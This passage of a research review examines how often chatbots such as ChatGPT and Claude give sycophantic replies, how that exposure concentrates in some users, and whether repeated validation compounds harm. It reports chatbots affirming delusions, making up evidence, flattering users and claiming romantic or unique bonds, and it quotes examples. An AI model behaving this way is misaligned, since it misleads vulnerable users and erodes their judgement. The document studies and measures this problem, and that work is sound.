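The average also hides how often the most affected users sent such messages. By the July numbers, about 1.05 million people sent 5.4 million messages with signs of attachment. If 90% of these people sent one each, the remaining 105,000 would have sent about 42 each on average. The number of people who sent at least 20 could be between zero and about 230,000.

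We also can't tell how the messages were spread over time. Five messages could come from one evening or from five different days. Over a year, the share of users affected would be 0.15% if the same people showed signs of attachment every week, and about 7.5% if a new random group showed them each week.

### Why these flags do not measure sycophancy

OpenAI's flags describe the user's state, not whether ChatGPT's reply was sycophantic. Someone who tells ChatGPT that they prefer it to real people may well be flagged, even if the reply encourages them to spend time with others, as the model reply in OpenAI's example does. A person who gets inflated praise for a business plan every day would not be flagged.

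OpenAI also assessed the replies in these conversations. Its standards rule out affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress, a behavior that overlaps with sycophancy. In real traffic, an update to GPT-5 cut the share of replies that fell short of the standards by about 80% for emotional reliance and 65% for challenging conversations about mental health. OpenAI published only these reductions, not the rates before and after the update.

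Without those rates, we can't work out how many people received poor replies repeatedly. An 80% reduction in the share of poor replies in conversations about emotional reliance could mean a fall from 10% to 2% or from 50% to 10%. In the first case, a user with five such exchanges in a week would have had a 41% chance of at least one poor reply before the update and a 10% chance after it, if the replies were independent. In the second case, the chances would have been 97% and 41%.

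OpenAI also reported compliance rates on difficult test conversations, such as 97% for the updated model and 50% for the previous GPT-5 on emotional reliance. These rates can't be used to estimate repeated exposure, because OpenAI chose test cases that were likely to produce bad replies and says the error rates don't represent average traffic.

### Why the two suicide figures do not form a pair

OpenAI also gives a pair of figures for suicide, but the two use different criteria. It reports that 0.15% of users have conversations that include *explicit* indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.05% of messages contain *explicit or implicit* indicators of suicidal ideation or intent. Since the second criterion is broader, many of those messages may come from people outside the 0.15%.

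Gizmodo converted the shares into 1.2 million people and nine million messages. Dividing the messages by the people gives 7.5, which is at best an upper limit on the average number of such messages per person in that group.

Gizmodo also added up the user shares for psychosis or mania, suicide and emotional reliance, and got a total of nearly three million people. OpenAI notes that some users show signs of more than one kind of risk, so the actual number of people is lower.

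### Anthropic's sycophancy rate for personal guidance

Anthropic measured sycophancy directly. It drew a random sample of 1 million conversations and filtered for unique users, which left roughly 639,000. In about 6% of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of those guidance conversations, but in 25% of the ones about relationships and 38% of the ones about spirituality.

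Relationship sessions made up 12% of the guidance sessions but about a third of the sycophantic ones. Anyone who keeps returning to the same relationship problem would therefore be exposed to sycophancy repeatedly, but we can't tell from the study how many people do this.

Each of these sessions comes from a different user, so the ordinary formula gives a valid confidence interval for the overall rate, about 8.7% to 9.3%. But with only one session per user, the data can't show whether the same person encounters sycophancy in more than one session.

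Suppose that everyone who asks about relationships has a 25% chance of encountering sycophancy in each session, independently of their other sessions. After five sessions, about 10% of these people would have encountered it at least three times, and only one in a thousand would have encountered it every time. If instead a quarter of the people encountered it in every session and the rest never did, a quarter would have encountered it all five times. A sample with one session per person would show a rate of 25% in both cases.

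The sessions that Anthropic set aside could help to distinguish these cases. About 361,000 of the original million came from people who already had another session in the sample. If 6% of those also sought guidance, that would be more than 21,000 further guidance sessions. Among people with two guidance sessions, Anthropic could check how often both were sycophantic when one was. That rate would be close to the overall rate if users didn't differ, and much higher if the same people were affected repeatedly. Anthropic could also compare sessions on the same subject to find out whether topic explains the difference.

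The filter also changes how much heavy users count toward the 9%. Someone with 100 conversations in the period was far more likely to be sampled than someone with one, but counted only once after the filter. Heavy users therefore count for more than they would in a rate averaged across users, but less than in an ordinary per-session rate.

### Pushback and earlier sycophancy

Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the sessions in which users pushed back, compared with 9% of those in which they didn't. Relationship sessions can explain only a little of this gap, even though they had more sycophancy than other sessions and more pushback (21%, against an average of 15%). If pushback made no difference within a topic, the larger share of relationship sessions among those with pushback would produce a gap of only about one percentage point.

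A person who often argues with the chatbot might therefore encounter sycophancy more often than others. But the study recorded pushback by session, so it can't show whether the same people push back every time.

The 9% figure also doesn't measure repetition within a session. A session in which Claude gave in once counts the same as one in which it flattered the user for an hour.

Anthropic tested how newer models respond once a conversation has turned sycophantic. It took real conversations in which earlier versions of Claude had been sycophantic, gave part of each one to a newer model as if that model had written the earlier replies, and graded what it wrote next. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6. This suggests that a run of sycophantic replies may now be more likely to stop. But the test can't measure how common such runs are, because Anthropic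 selected the conversations for earlier failures, from those where users had pressed the feedback button.

### Severe cases in 1.5 million sessions

Sharma and colleagues studied rarer and more serious problems. A small model first removed sessions with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233 of the 1,499,397. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each remaining session from none to severe on three kinds of risk. The most common severe risk was "reality distortion potential", in which the chatbot might, for example, confirm a delusion or present invented information as fact. It was rated severe in 0.076% of all sessions, or about 1,140.

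The word "potential" is there because the researchers could usually see from a transcript what Claude had told the user, but not what the user believed or did afterwards. In 0.048% of sessions, they found signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief, and they consider this figure a lower bound.

Sycophantic validation was the most common mechanism in the roughly 7,200 sessions with moderate or severe reality distortion potential. Outright fabrication was rare. In most cases, the user stated a belief and asked Claude to confirm it, Claude did, and the user built on the answer.

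The 0.076% figure covers only severe reality distortion, not all sycophancy. The study's scale classes sycophancy about a minor factual matter as mild, and Anthropic estimates that mild cases occur in about 1 in 60 sessions, more than 20 times as often as severe ones. The scale for reality distortion also leaves out bad advice on subjective matters, so excessive praise for a weak novel might not count at all. These exclusions help explain how the same company's chatbot can have a rate of 9% in one study and less than 0.1% in another.

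### What a single transcript shows about repetition

The study by Sharma and colleagues shows repetition within sessions better than the guidance study does. In one group of severe sessions, Claude validated users' beliefs about surveillance and persecution over roughly 30 to 50 exchanges or more. The grader had to consider how densely the problem occurred, with one instance every 5–10 messages counting as high density. But it also had to weigh the stakes, so a single confident answer on a very dangerous matter could get the same rating as a long run of them. We therefore can't convert the rating into a number of sycophantic responses.

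Counting by session can even make such behaviour look rarer than counting by response would. If the average session had 10 responses and each of the 1,140 severe sessions contained 30 sycophantic ones, those would make up 0.23% of all responses, three times the published share of severe sessions.

Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so they couldn't follow users across sessions. Some transcripts still contained signs of earlier sessions. In one group, users had written memory documents and set up "verification handshakes" to preserve a relationship with an AI persona from one session to the next. These users had evidently come back, but the study can't show how often, or how Claude treated them each time.

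Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe reality distortion potential. The weekly total of about 532,000 could involve 532,000 people once each, or the same 76,000 people every day.

### What repeated users do to the confidence intervals

Sharma and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals calculated with the Wilson method, which treats sessions as independent. For a rate of 0.076%, the interval is about 0.072% to 0.081%. In their appendix, they describe a random sample of interactions and don't mention a limit of one per user, so the same person could probably appear several times.

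Two other samples suggest how often this might happen. The guidance study's original million sessions came from about 639,000 users, an average of 1.56 each. Anthropic's *Appendix to “How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship”* (2025) describes a random sample of about 4.5 million sessions from 13 days in April 2025. Within each type of emotional conversation, such as coaching or companionship, users had no more than 1.15 sessions on average. This average is naturally lower because it excludes the same users' sessions on other subjects.

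The researchers sampled sessions at random, so the Wilson interval is valid for that one week of Claude's traffic. It should be wider only if a reader wants to generalise to other users or weeks.

The effect is probably modest. Suppose users averaged 1.56 sessions in the December sample and the number per user followed a geometric distribution, in which each higher count is less likely than the one before by the same factor. A session would then come, on average, from a user with about 2.1 sampled sessions. Even if all of a user's sessions had the same label (ρ = 1), the design effect would be only 2.1, and the interval would widen to about 0.070% to 0.083%. A few accounts with hundreds of sampled sessions could widen it much more.

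Classifier errors could matter more than repeated users. In a separate test, the screening model wrongly removed about 12% of sessions with moderate or severe potential. If it removed the same share of severe cases here, the true rate would be about 0.086%, above both intervals.

The main grader agreed exactly with a human in 74% of 350 ratings and came within one level in 96%. The ratings were clustered, with seven for each of only 50 conversations. Mistakes between neighbouring levels also matter because moderate cases were about five times as common as severe ones. If the grader wrongly rated 10% of the moderate sessions as severe, those errors would make up more than half of the reported severe cases.

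### Why few repeated users in a sample proves little

Anthropic's random sample had 1.15 sessions per user, which shows that heavy users did not drive the results. Anthropic warns against taking this low figure as evidence that hardly anyone returns often.

Sampling sessions hides repeat users. Suppose someone has 50 companionship sessions in two weeks, and a company samples one session in 100 at random. That person has a 61% chance of not appearing in the sample and only a 9% chance of appearing more than once. Most such users who do appear would look as if they had used the chatbot once.

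### Later figures

Newer publications contain more per-user figures, but none for sycophancy. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT and that fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours in a row, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The second figure is useful because it gives the share of users above a high threshold. Three hours is at least 12 times the daily average, so the average alone would not reveal such use. But time spent on ChatGPT does not measure exposure to sycophancy, since a teenager could spend three hours on mathematics homework without getting a sycophantic reply, or get several in ten minutes.

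According to the same OpenAI report, in nearly half of the teenagers' conversations in which a break reminder appeared, the user took a break or ended the chat within five minutes. Because this figure counts conversations rather than users, it can't show whether the heaviest users ignore the reminders every time.

OpenAI's more recent figures on model behaviour are measured per response. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that newer models followed OpenAI's safety policies in roughly 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. At a 1% failure rate, a conversation with 100 such responses would still have a 63% chance of at least one failure if failures were independent.

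OpenAI also said that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor, but an average reduction doesn't show whether the most exposed users benefited.

Outside researchers can't yet study repeated exposure with Anthropic's data. In a pilot that began in 2026, Anthropic ran studies for three research groups on about 250,000 conversations each and gave them descriptions and counts of the patterns. According to the *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), each study has its own random sample and time window, and Anthropic does not yet support research that follows users over time. This makes it harder to identify individuals by combining studies, but it also means researchers can't tell whether the same people are affected again.

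Mills Rodrigo (2026), in *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*, blames much of the lack of public knowledge on "intentional opacity" at the big technology companies. Privacy is also an obstacle, because following users across sessions reveals more about them than reading isolated transcripts. However, OpenAI and Anthropic already link some of their data to accounts. Anthropic did so to keep one session per user in the guidance study, and its research tool drops any group of conversations that comes from too few accounts. OpenAI counted each user's daily messages for the study by Chatterji and colleagues.

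In its summary of the disempowerment study, Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards work mainly on individual exchanges and may miss problems that develop over time. It suggests that user-level research could help it recognise sustained patterns.

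## What do studies of users' full chat histories show?

Most company figures cover a single week, or one session per person. Three studies followed the same people over months or years. The first measured sycophancy, but only in people who said a chatbot had harmed them. The other two followed thousands of ordinary users and measured emotional cues or habits of use.

### Nineteen people who reported harm

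Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, analysed 391,562 messages in 4,761 sessions from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. Many came from a support group for such users, and others had appeared in news stories. Of the messages with a recorded model, 81% involved GPT-4o and 12% involved GPT-5. This study is separate from *DelusionEval*, by Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026).

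Some of the logs are incomplete. Five people submitted only one session each. ChatGPT stores a session as a tree, which branches whenever the user edits a message or asks for a new answer. The team kept one branch per session, so some replies that people read and then regenerated are missing. If people mostly regenerate answers they dislike, the logs will look more agreeable than the replies people read.

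The team wrote 28 codes for things that users or chatbots did, such as a chatbot claiming to be sentient. They used a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to score how well each message matched each code from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of at least 7 counted as a match.

To check the labels, three people judged each of 560 messages, 20 for each of the 28 codes. Half were messages the model had flagged and half were random. Cohen's kappa between the model and the human majority was 0.566, which is moderate agreement. The model mostly erred by flagging too much. People confirmed only 183 of its 299 flags, while it missed just 8 of the 191 matches that people found. Among the random messages, across all codes, the model flagged 49, about twice the 25 that people flagged.

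### What counted as sycophancy

Moore and colleagues list six codes as sycophancy, but one of their tables puts the last, claims of a unique connection, under relationships. The pooled rates below are based on the assumption that the chatbot wrote half of all messages.

| The chatbot... | Average of participants' rates | Pooled rate | Participants with at least 5 | Flags that people confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
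| Affirms or encourages the user | 65.0% | 69% | 19 | 15 of 18 |
| Ascribes grand significance to the user or their ideas | 37.5% | 39% | 19 | 4 of 13 |
| Summarises what the user said | 36.3% | 40% | 19 | 3 of 9 |
| Says that others admire the user | 3.6% | 5% | 15 | 0 of 2 |
| Explains away counterevidence | 2.7% | 3% | 16 | No flags in the check |
| Claims a unique connection with the user | 7.7% | 10% | 17 | 7 of 11 |

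Summaries are the most doubtful item. The code covers replies that restate the user's message to show understanding, unless the user asked for a summary. Good listeners often do this, and a summary can be accurate without agreeing with anything. It would not count as sycophancy under the test by Li and colleagues described earlier, which requires a move toward the user's view that reduces accuracy, scrutiny or caution. The code for affirmation is also broad, because it includes emotional reassurance without any praise.

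The "grand significance" code is much closer to sycophancy in the sense used here. One chatbot told a user that they had "birthed the age of conscious emergence". But people confirmed only 4 of its 13 flags in the check. If the same share of all its flags were correct, the rate would be about 12% instead of 37.5%, though with so few flags checked, that estimate could easily be off by half.

Moore and colleagues found sycophancy in more than 70% of the chatbots' messages. That figure can't be compared with Anthropic's 9%, because it depends heavily on the broad codes and because Anthropic counted guidance sessions rather than messages.

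### Nineteen people who count as six or seven

The participants contributed very different amounts. One person supplied 121,415 messages, 31% of the total, and the two largest contributors together supplied 48%. Five people supplied less than 1% between them. The effective number of participants, which is one divided by the sum of their squared shares, depends on the unit used to measure those shares.

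| Unit | Largest participant's share | Effective number of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | 31% | 6.5 |
| Sessions | 21% | 8.8 |
| People | 5% | 19 |

A rate that pools all messages therefore mostly reflects six or seven of the 19 participants. Averaging each participant's rate avoids this, but it gives the person with 125 messages as much weight as the person with 121,415.

The figure of over 70% weights participants equally. The paper also reports that over 80% of chatbot messages are sycophantic. Pooling all participants' messages could explain at least part of the gap, because all six codes have a higher rate when messages are pooled than when participants' rates are averaged. But one message can match several codes, and the published counts don't show how much the codes overlap, so it's unclear whether pooling explains the whole gap.

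The choice of average matters far more for romantic interest. The average participant's rate was 9.1% of chatbot messages, but the pooled rate was about 23%. Some of the heaviest users must have received such messages very often.

The 391,562 messages also give less precision than they seem to. A message picked at random comes from a participant with about 60,000 messages. Even if the correlation within participants (ρ) were only 0.05, the full set would estimate a pooled rate among similar people about as precisely as 130 independent messages.

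Moore and colleagues allowed for this in their analysis of session length by clustering standard errors by participant. They used each message's codes to predict how many more messages the session would have, given how far along it was. After a message in which either side expressed romantic interest, the rest of the session was more than twice as long on average. Sessions also tended to last longer after the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or their ideas.

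Clustering by participant was the right choice, but 19 clusters is far below the usual minimum of about 50, and the clusters are very unequal in size, so the true intervals are probably wider than the published ones. The result is also a correlation, and people who want a long romantic session may simply tend to have one.

Another result mixes differences between people with changes within a conversation. After a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot expressed it within three messages were 7.4 times the baseline odds. The baseline pools all participants, but romantic talk was concentrated in certain people's logs, so the messages that follow a romantic remark come mostly from those logs. Some of the increase would therefore appear even if the remark had no effect on the chatbot. Comparing each participant only with themselves would remove this problem.

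### What the harmed group can and cannot tell us

These logs do show how large sustained exposure can get. Dates are available for 11 participants, whose logs cover about one to three years. The lightest user among them received an average of about 22 chatbot messages a week, and the heaviest about 730. If 70% of each user's chatbot messages were sycophantic, that would be about 16 a week for the lightest user and 510 for the heaviest. Counting only grand significance, at the corrected rate of 12%, the figures would be about 3 and 84. The lightest user's average would therefore be above the threshold of five a week under the broader definition and below it under the narrower one, while the heaviest user's would be far above it under both.

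Of the 14 people with more than one session, 12 had their longest session in the first half of their history, and four had it within the first 6%, so exposure did not simply build up over time.

But the researchers chose these people because they had been harmed, so we can't tell from their logs how common such exposure is. Suppose that 20 of 100,000 users come to harm and that all 20 had sustained exposure. The share of exposed users who were harmed would be 2% if 1,000 users had sustained exposure, but only 0.04% if 50,000 did. A study of only the 20 harmed people would look the same in both cases.

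The logs also aren't enough to establish that sycophancy caused the harm. The study has no comparison group of unharmed users whose logs the team coded in the same way. All 19 people received at least five messages of each of the three most common kinds, but the codes are so broad that most regular users might reach five over a year or more. If 95% of regular users did, there would be a 38% chance that everyone in a random group of 19 did too.

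The influence could also run the other way, since someone who is becoming unwell may write more and press harder for agreement. Moore and colleagues had no clinical records for their participants, and they call for longitudinal studies to test what causes what.

### Emotional cues among heavy voice users

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied a much larger group in late 2024. Phang and colleagues followed people who, on at least one day, were among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets people talk to the chatbot aloud. About 6,000 of them held more than 80% of their conversations in English. For each person, the team calculated the share of voice conversations that contained each emotional cue, such as the user seeking support.

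Most cues appeared in less than 1% of conversations, or never, for the majority of people. Among the top tenth of people, the cues appeared regularly, and a few people had them in more than half of their conversations. Chance can't explain this gap, because if everyone had a rate of 5%, someone with 20 conversations would have about a 1 in 90 million chance of a cue in at least half of them.

This looks like the concentrated case, but many of these cues, like OpenAI's flags for distress, describe the user rather than the chatbot's reply. The top tenth of these 6,000 people is also a tiny part of ChatGPT's user base. In a separate comparison, most cues were 3–10 times as common in voice conversations as in text, so the pattern may differ among people who type.

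The distribution of cues hardly differed between people with and without custom instructions. This is some evidence against the idea that saved instructions create the most exposed group, at least for emotional cues. But the comparison did not separate instructions by content. It grouped requests for brutal honesty with requests for a loving companion, and their effects could cancel out.

Phang and colleagues also checked whether people's rates changed over the study's roughly three months. For each person with at least 14 days of use, they fitted a straight line to the daily share of conversations with each cue. Most people's rates stayed flat or fell, while a small group's rose. People entered the study on a day of unusually heavy use, so some decline might have happened anyway. Still, this is one of the few published attempts to check whether the same users keep having such conversations.

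The controlled trial by the same team followed 981 people for 28 days, who were instructed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. A few used it far more. The heaviest users also had emotional cues in a larger share of their conversations. If sycophancy follows the same pattern, heavy users will often also receive sycophantic responses at a high rate.

### Heavy users of Copilot

Heavy use doesn't always mean emotional use, however. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) followed 11,905 people who appeared to be new users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. Programming made up 8.9% of conversations in the most active group, who used it on at least 26 days, and 5.1% in the least active group. Small talk made up 1.5% and 2.4%, respectively. But among people in the ChatGPT trial who could choose their own topics, small talk took up a larger share as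 use increased.

The two groups differed in many ways. For example, the trial paid its participants. But the contrast means a company can't assume its heaviest users are the most exposed.

Most Copilot users were active on only a few days, while a small share were active on many. People who were active on more days also held more conversations per day and sent more messages in each, so the number of responses a person received grew faster than their number of active days. To study frequent users, Hicke and Tomlinson sampled about 250 people for each number of active days from 1 to 49, plus about 250 with 50 or more. Conversations in this sample had 6.0 messages on average, compared with 4.6 in a random sample of all conversations.

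Individual users' habits changed little over the six months. The differences between light and heavy users were about ten times as large as the changes within a person's history. Copilot users as a whole did change, but mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. The sycophancy rate could likewise fall because newcomers ask about subjects that draw less sycophancy, while the people already exposed see no improvement.

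Copilot users also covered 10–30% fewer kinds of tasks and subjects by the end of their history than at the start. If sycophancy depends on the subject, this suggests that a user who encounters a high rate of it one month will often encounter a high rate the next. The evidence is indirect, though, because the study used coarse categories and didn't measure sycophancy. Hicke and Tomlinson also note that opposite changes in different people would cancel out in the study's averages.

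### When one person looks like several

Hicke and Tomlinson could recognise returning Copilot users by their account logins and cookies. For WildChat, they had to rely on its scrambled IP addresses, which can split one person's history or merge several people's.

Splitting one person's responses across several addresses makes repeated exposure hard to see. Suppose everyone in the concentrated case spread their 20 weekly responses evenly over four addresses, such as home, work, a phone and a café. The number of apparent users with at least ten sycophantic responses would drop from 999 to zero, because no address would have more than five responses. About 1,300 of the 400,000 addresses would still reach five, so the share with sustained exposure would appear to be 0.33% instead of 1%.

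Merging causes the opposite error, since a university network can look like one extremely heavy user. Hicke and Tomlinson therefore excluded addresses linked to more than three countries, states or languages, and all addresses with more than 161 conversations. This removed 3,099 addresses, which were fewer than 0.2% of the total but accounted for about 21% of the conversations.

The filter could remove the people who matter most to a study of repeated exposure, though it is a sensible precaution for a study of average habits. Eight of the 19 people studied by Moore and colleagues had more than 161 sessions each, and those eight accounted for 80% of the messages. The filter would have removed all eight if each had used WildChat from a single address.

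The people who remain in WildChat aren't typical either. Their chats were closer in subject and task to those of Copilot's most active users than to those of its light users. Later parts of the collection also contain many automated requests built from identical templates. A sycophancy rate per address in WildChat would therefore not be a trustworthy estimate of the rate per user on a mainstream chatbot.

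### No count for ordinary users

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured how many sycophantic responses each user receives in ordinary use. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* searched Reddit posts and comments from July to December 2025 for 73 keywords related to sycophancy. Its counts show how often people discussed the problem, but they don't measure each user's exposure, because one user can post many times and many people who receive flattery may never post.

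The missing study of sycophancy per user could use an existing kind of system. OpenAI's study of voice users produced a rate for each person without anyone reading the chats, but none of its 25 classifiers tested for sycophancy.

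## Does repeated validation do more harm than the same number of scattered responses?

Sixteen sycophantic responses to one person may do more or less harm than one response each to 16 people, depending on how harm grows with exposure. If h(y) is the harm to a user who receives y sycophantic responses in a week, the total harm across users is Σh(yᵢ). The table applies five possible versions of h to the running example, where every user has a 1% rate in the uniform case and 1,000 of the 100,000 users have an 80% rate in the concentrated case. One unit is the harm from a single isolated response, except in the last row, which counts people harmed.

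| How harm grows | h(y) | Uniform case | Concentrated case |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the number of responses | y | 20,000 | 19,960 |
| Only the first response does harm | 1 if y ≥ 1 | 18,209 | 4,886 |
| Each response adds half as much as the one before | 2(1 − ½ʸ) | 19,080 | 5,920 |
| With the square of the number | y² | 23,800 | 263,300 |
| Harm begins at five responses | 1 if y ≥ 5 | 0.14 | 1,000 |

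If harm is proportional to the number of sycophantic responses a person receives, the two cases are equally bad, and a company can estimate the harm from the per-response rate and the total number of responses. If the first response causes most of the harm, the uniform case is worse because it reaches about 18,200 people instead of 4,900. If harm begins only at the fifth response, the uniform case harms almost nobody and the concentrated case harms 1,000 people. Concentration increases total harm when each further response adds more harm than the one before, and reduces it when each adds less.

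How harm grows with repeated validation may depend on the type of harm. One bad reply can be enough to make someone send an angry message, while a settled delusion probably takes longer to form. The formulas also count all sycophantic responses as equally serious and leave out the other responses the user receives, which might correct the damage.

### What a single exchange does

One sycophantic reply can change how people judge a conflict. The final version of the study by Cheng and colleagues, published in *Science* in March 2026, has three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the first two, people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. They then read one reply that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions. In the third, people discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows the difference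 sycophancy made on scales from 1 to 7.

| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reply, warm or machine-like in style | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| One reply, presented as from a human or an AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Eight-turn chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

For this kind of harm, the results rule out a strict threshold at five responses. They can't show whether a second reply adds more or less harm than the first, because the researchers did not vary the number of replies. The effect may have been smaller in the longer chat because people hold firmer views about their own conflicts than about imagined ones, so the difference doesn't show that extra replies reduce harm.

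The rating scale limits how far the effect could build up. In the first experiment, the published differences imply an average rating of about 3.3 after a disapproving reply and 5.3 after an endorsing one. Another increase of that size would exceed the top of the scale, so later replies about the same conflict probably add less. But a user who brings a new conflict every day could experience the full effect of a first reply each time, and the harm would then be roughly proportional to the number of conflicts.

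Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, so part of the gap may come from disapproval making people less sure of themselves. They had no neutral group because participants often read neutral replies as approval. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, used a neutral chatbot for comparison. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot did not make people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. These outcomes differ from the ones in the table, but the result suggests that a single exchange may have a smaller effect when the alternative is a neutral reply.

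One exposure to sycophancy may also lead to more. In two of the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants who saw sycophantic responses rated their likelihood of returning to the chatbot 13% higher than those who saw disapproving ones. Sharma and colleagues found that users approved more of sessions that could disempower them. A sycophantic session might therefore help turn a light user into a heavily exposed one, though Cheng and colleagues asked people only whether they intended to return and did not check whether they returned.

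### Twelve conversations in three weeks

Ibrahim and colleagues also ran one of the few experiments on repeated exposure. They randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had 12 conversations over three weeks, each with at least seven turns, about situations such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. If nearly every reply affirmed the user, people in the sycophantic group received at least 28 such replies a week, far more than five.

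The effects were small. Satisfaction with real-world social interactions averaged 5.51 out of 7 in the sycophantic group and 5.70 in the neutral group, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The sycophantic group was also nearly as inclined to seek advice from the chatbot as from friends and family, and its preference for friends and family was 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's. The researchers found no significant effect on time spent with other people or on intellectual humility, the willingness to accept that one might be wrong.

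The shift in where people would seek advice appeared early and lasted all three weeks, which looks more like an effect that levels off than one that accelerates. But every chatbot group had the same number of sessions, so the experiment can't show whether 12 sessions do more harm than three. Users' sense that the chatbot understood them kept growing, even though it had no memory of earlier sessions.

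An average can hide unequal harm just as it can hide unequal exposure. An average drop of 0.19 points in satisfaction could mean that everyone lost 0.19 points or that one person in ten lost 1.9. Ibrahim and colleagues found no sign that the main effects were stronger in people with weaker social networks, more agreeable personalities or more trust in AI advice. This is evidence against some obvious guesses about who is vulnerable, but a general sample would include few people in a mental health crisis, so the result is weak evidence about them.

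In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three kinds of chatbot, without labels, and chose the one they most wanted to continue with. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, not that it gave the most useful advice. If users could set a chatbot's style and chose in the same way, a majority would have high exposure, compared with 1% in the concentrated case.

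### A month of daily conversations

A larger trial, reported in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), varied the number of sessions and how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user, for example through humour, simulated emotion and personal disclosures. The researchers adjusted this trait by adding a "steering vector" to the model's internal activations, which works like a dial for one trait. Sycophancy also rose as relationship-seeking increased. Over a range somewhat wider than the one in the trial, the model's score on sycophancy tests went from 36.9% to 88.6%.

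In the main study, 2,028 UK adults were assigned to talk to one of five versions of a chatbot for 5–10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Attachment and the chatbot's appeal were highest at a moderately relationship-seeking setting and lower at the strongest one. If sycophancy works the same way, a chatbot that flatters constantly could do less harm per response than one that flatters in moderation, because people would find the constant flattery off-putting.

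Another 1,506 people had only one session. After a month of daily conversations, people who used a relationship-seeking chatbot scored 5.8 points higher out of 100 on inclination to seek AI companionship in future than those who used a relationship-avoiding one. Among people who had one session, the difference was 1.3 points and not statistically significant. This suggests that repetition matters, but the one-session group answered a month later, so an early effect could have faded.

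Another comparison avoids that delay. At the end of their last session, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot. The odds that they did so were twice as high after a month of use as after one session. Kirk and colleagues did not randomly assign people to the two studies, so other differences between the groups may have contributed.

Greater attachment is not necessarily harmful, and relationship-seeking behaviour had no detectable effect on emotional or social health over the month. The experiments also leave open whether repeated validation does more harm, because neither randomly varied the number of sycophantic responses each person received. To learn how harm changes with that number, researchers could randomly assign people to receive 1, 4 or 16 such responses and measure every group after the same delay.

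### How one rate can lead to opposite outcomes

Even if everyone met sycophancy at the same rate, the harm could fall on only some of them. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, showed this with a simulated user who follows Bayes' rule, the mathematically correct way to update a belief on new evidence. The user wonders which of two statements is true, such as "vaccines are safe" and "vaccines are dangerous", and starts with 50% confidence in each. In the simulation, the first is true. Each round has four steps:

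1. The user states an opinion, choosing each statement with a probability equal to her current confidence in it.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true statement and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
3. With probability π, the chatbot replies sycophantically. It reports whatever would most strengthen the opinion she has just stated, even if it has to make the evidence up. Otherwise it picks one of the two pieces at random and reports it truthfully.
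4. The user updates her confidence, assuming that the chatbot is always impartial.

Each reply multiplies the odds in favour of the statement it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. To be 99% confident in the false statement, the user needs odds of 99 to 1. Since 1.5¹¹ is about 86 and 1.5¹² is about 130, the user reaches that confidence when replies supporting the false statement outnumber those supporting the true one by 12.

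Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and counted how many users ever became 99% confident in the false statement. Very few did with an impartial chatbot (π = 0), but half did at π = 1. Even at π = 0.1, the share was significantly higher than at π = 0.

We can also calculate the risk directly, because the user's belief moves one step up or down in each round. With no limit on the number of rounds, the chance of ever reaching false certainty is:

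| π | Chance of false certainty |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% |
| 0.5 | 31% |
| 0.8 | 44% |
| 1 | 50% |

At π = 0.8, 44% of users become certain of the false statement at some point, while most of the others become certain of the true one. They all started with the same beliefs and used the same chatbot, so the difference comes from chance in the early rounds. A user who happens to lean towards the false statement voices it more often, so the chatbot confirms it more often and she leans further towards it. A small group of harmed users therefore doesn't prove that the chatbot had a higher sycophancy rate with them than with others.

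In this model, the concentrated case is still worse than the uniform one. If all 100,000 users kept discussing one such question indefinitely, about 900 would reach false certainty in the uniform case and about 1,230 in the concentrated case. An impartial chatbot would leave about 770 falsely certain, so sycophancy adds about 130 people in the uniform case and 460 in the concentrated case.

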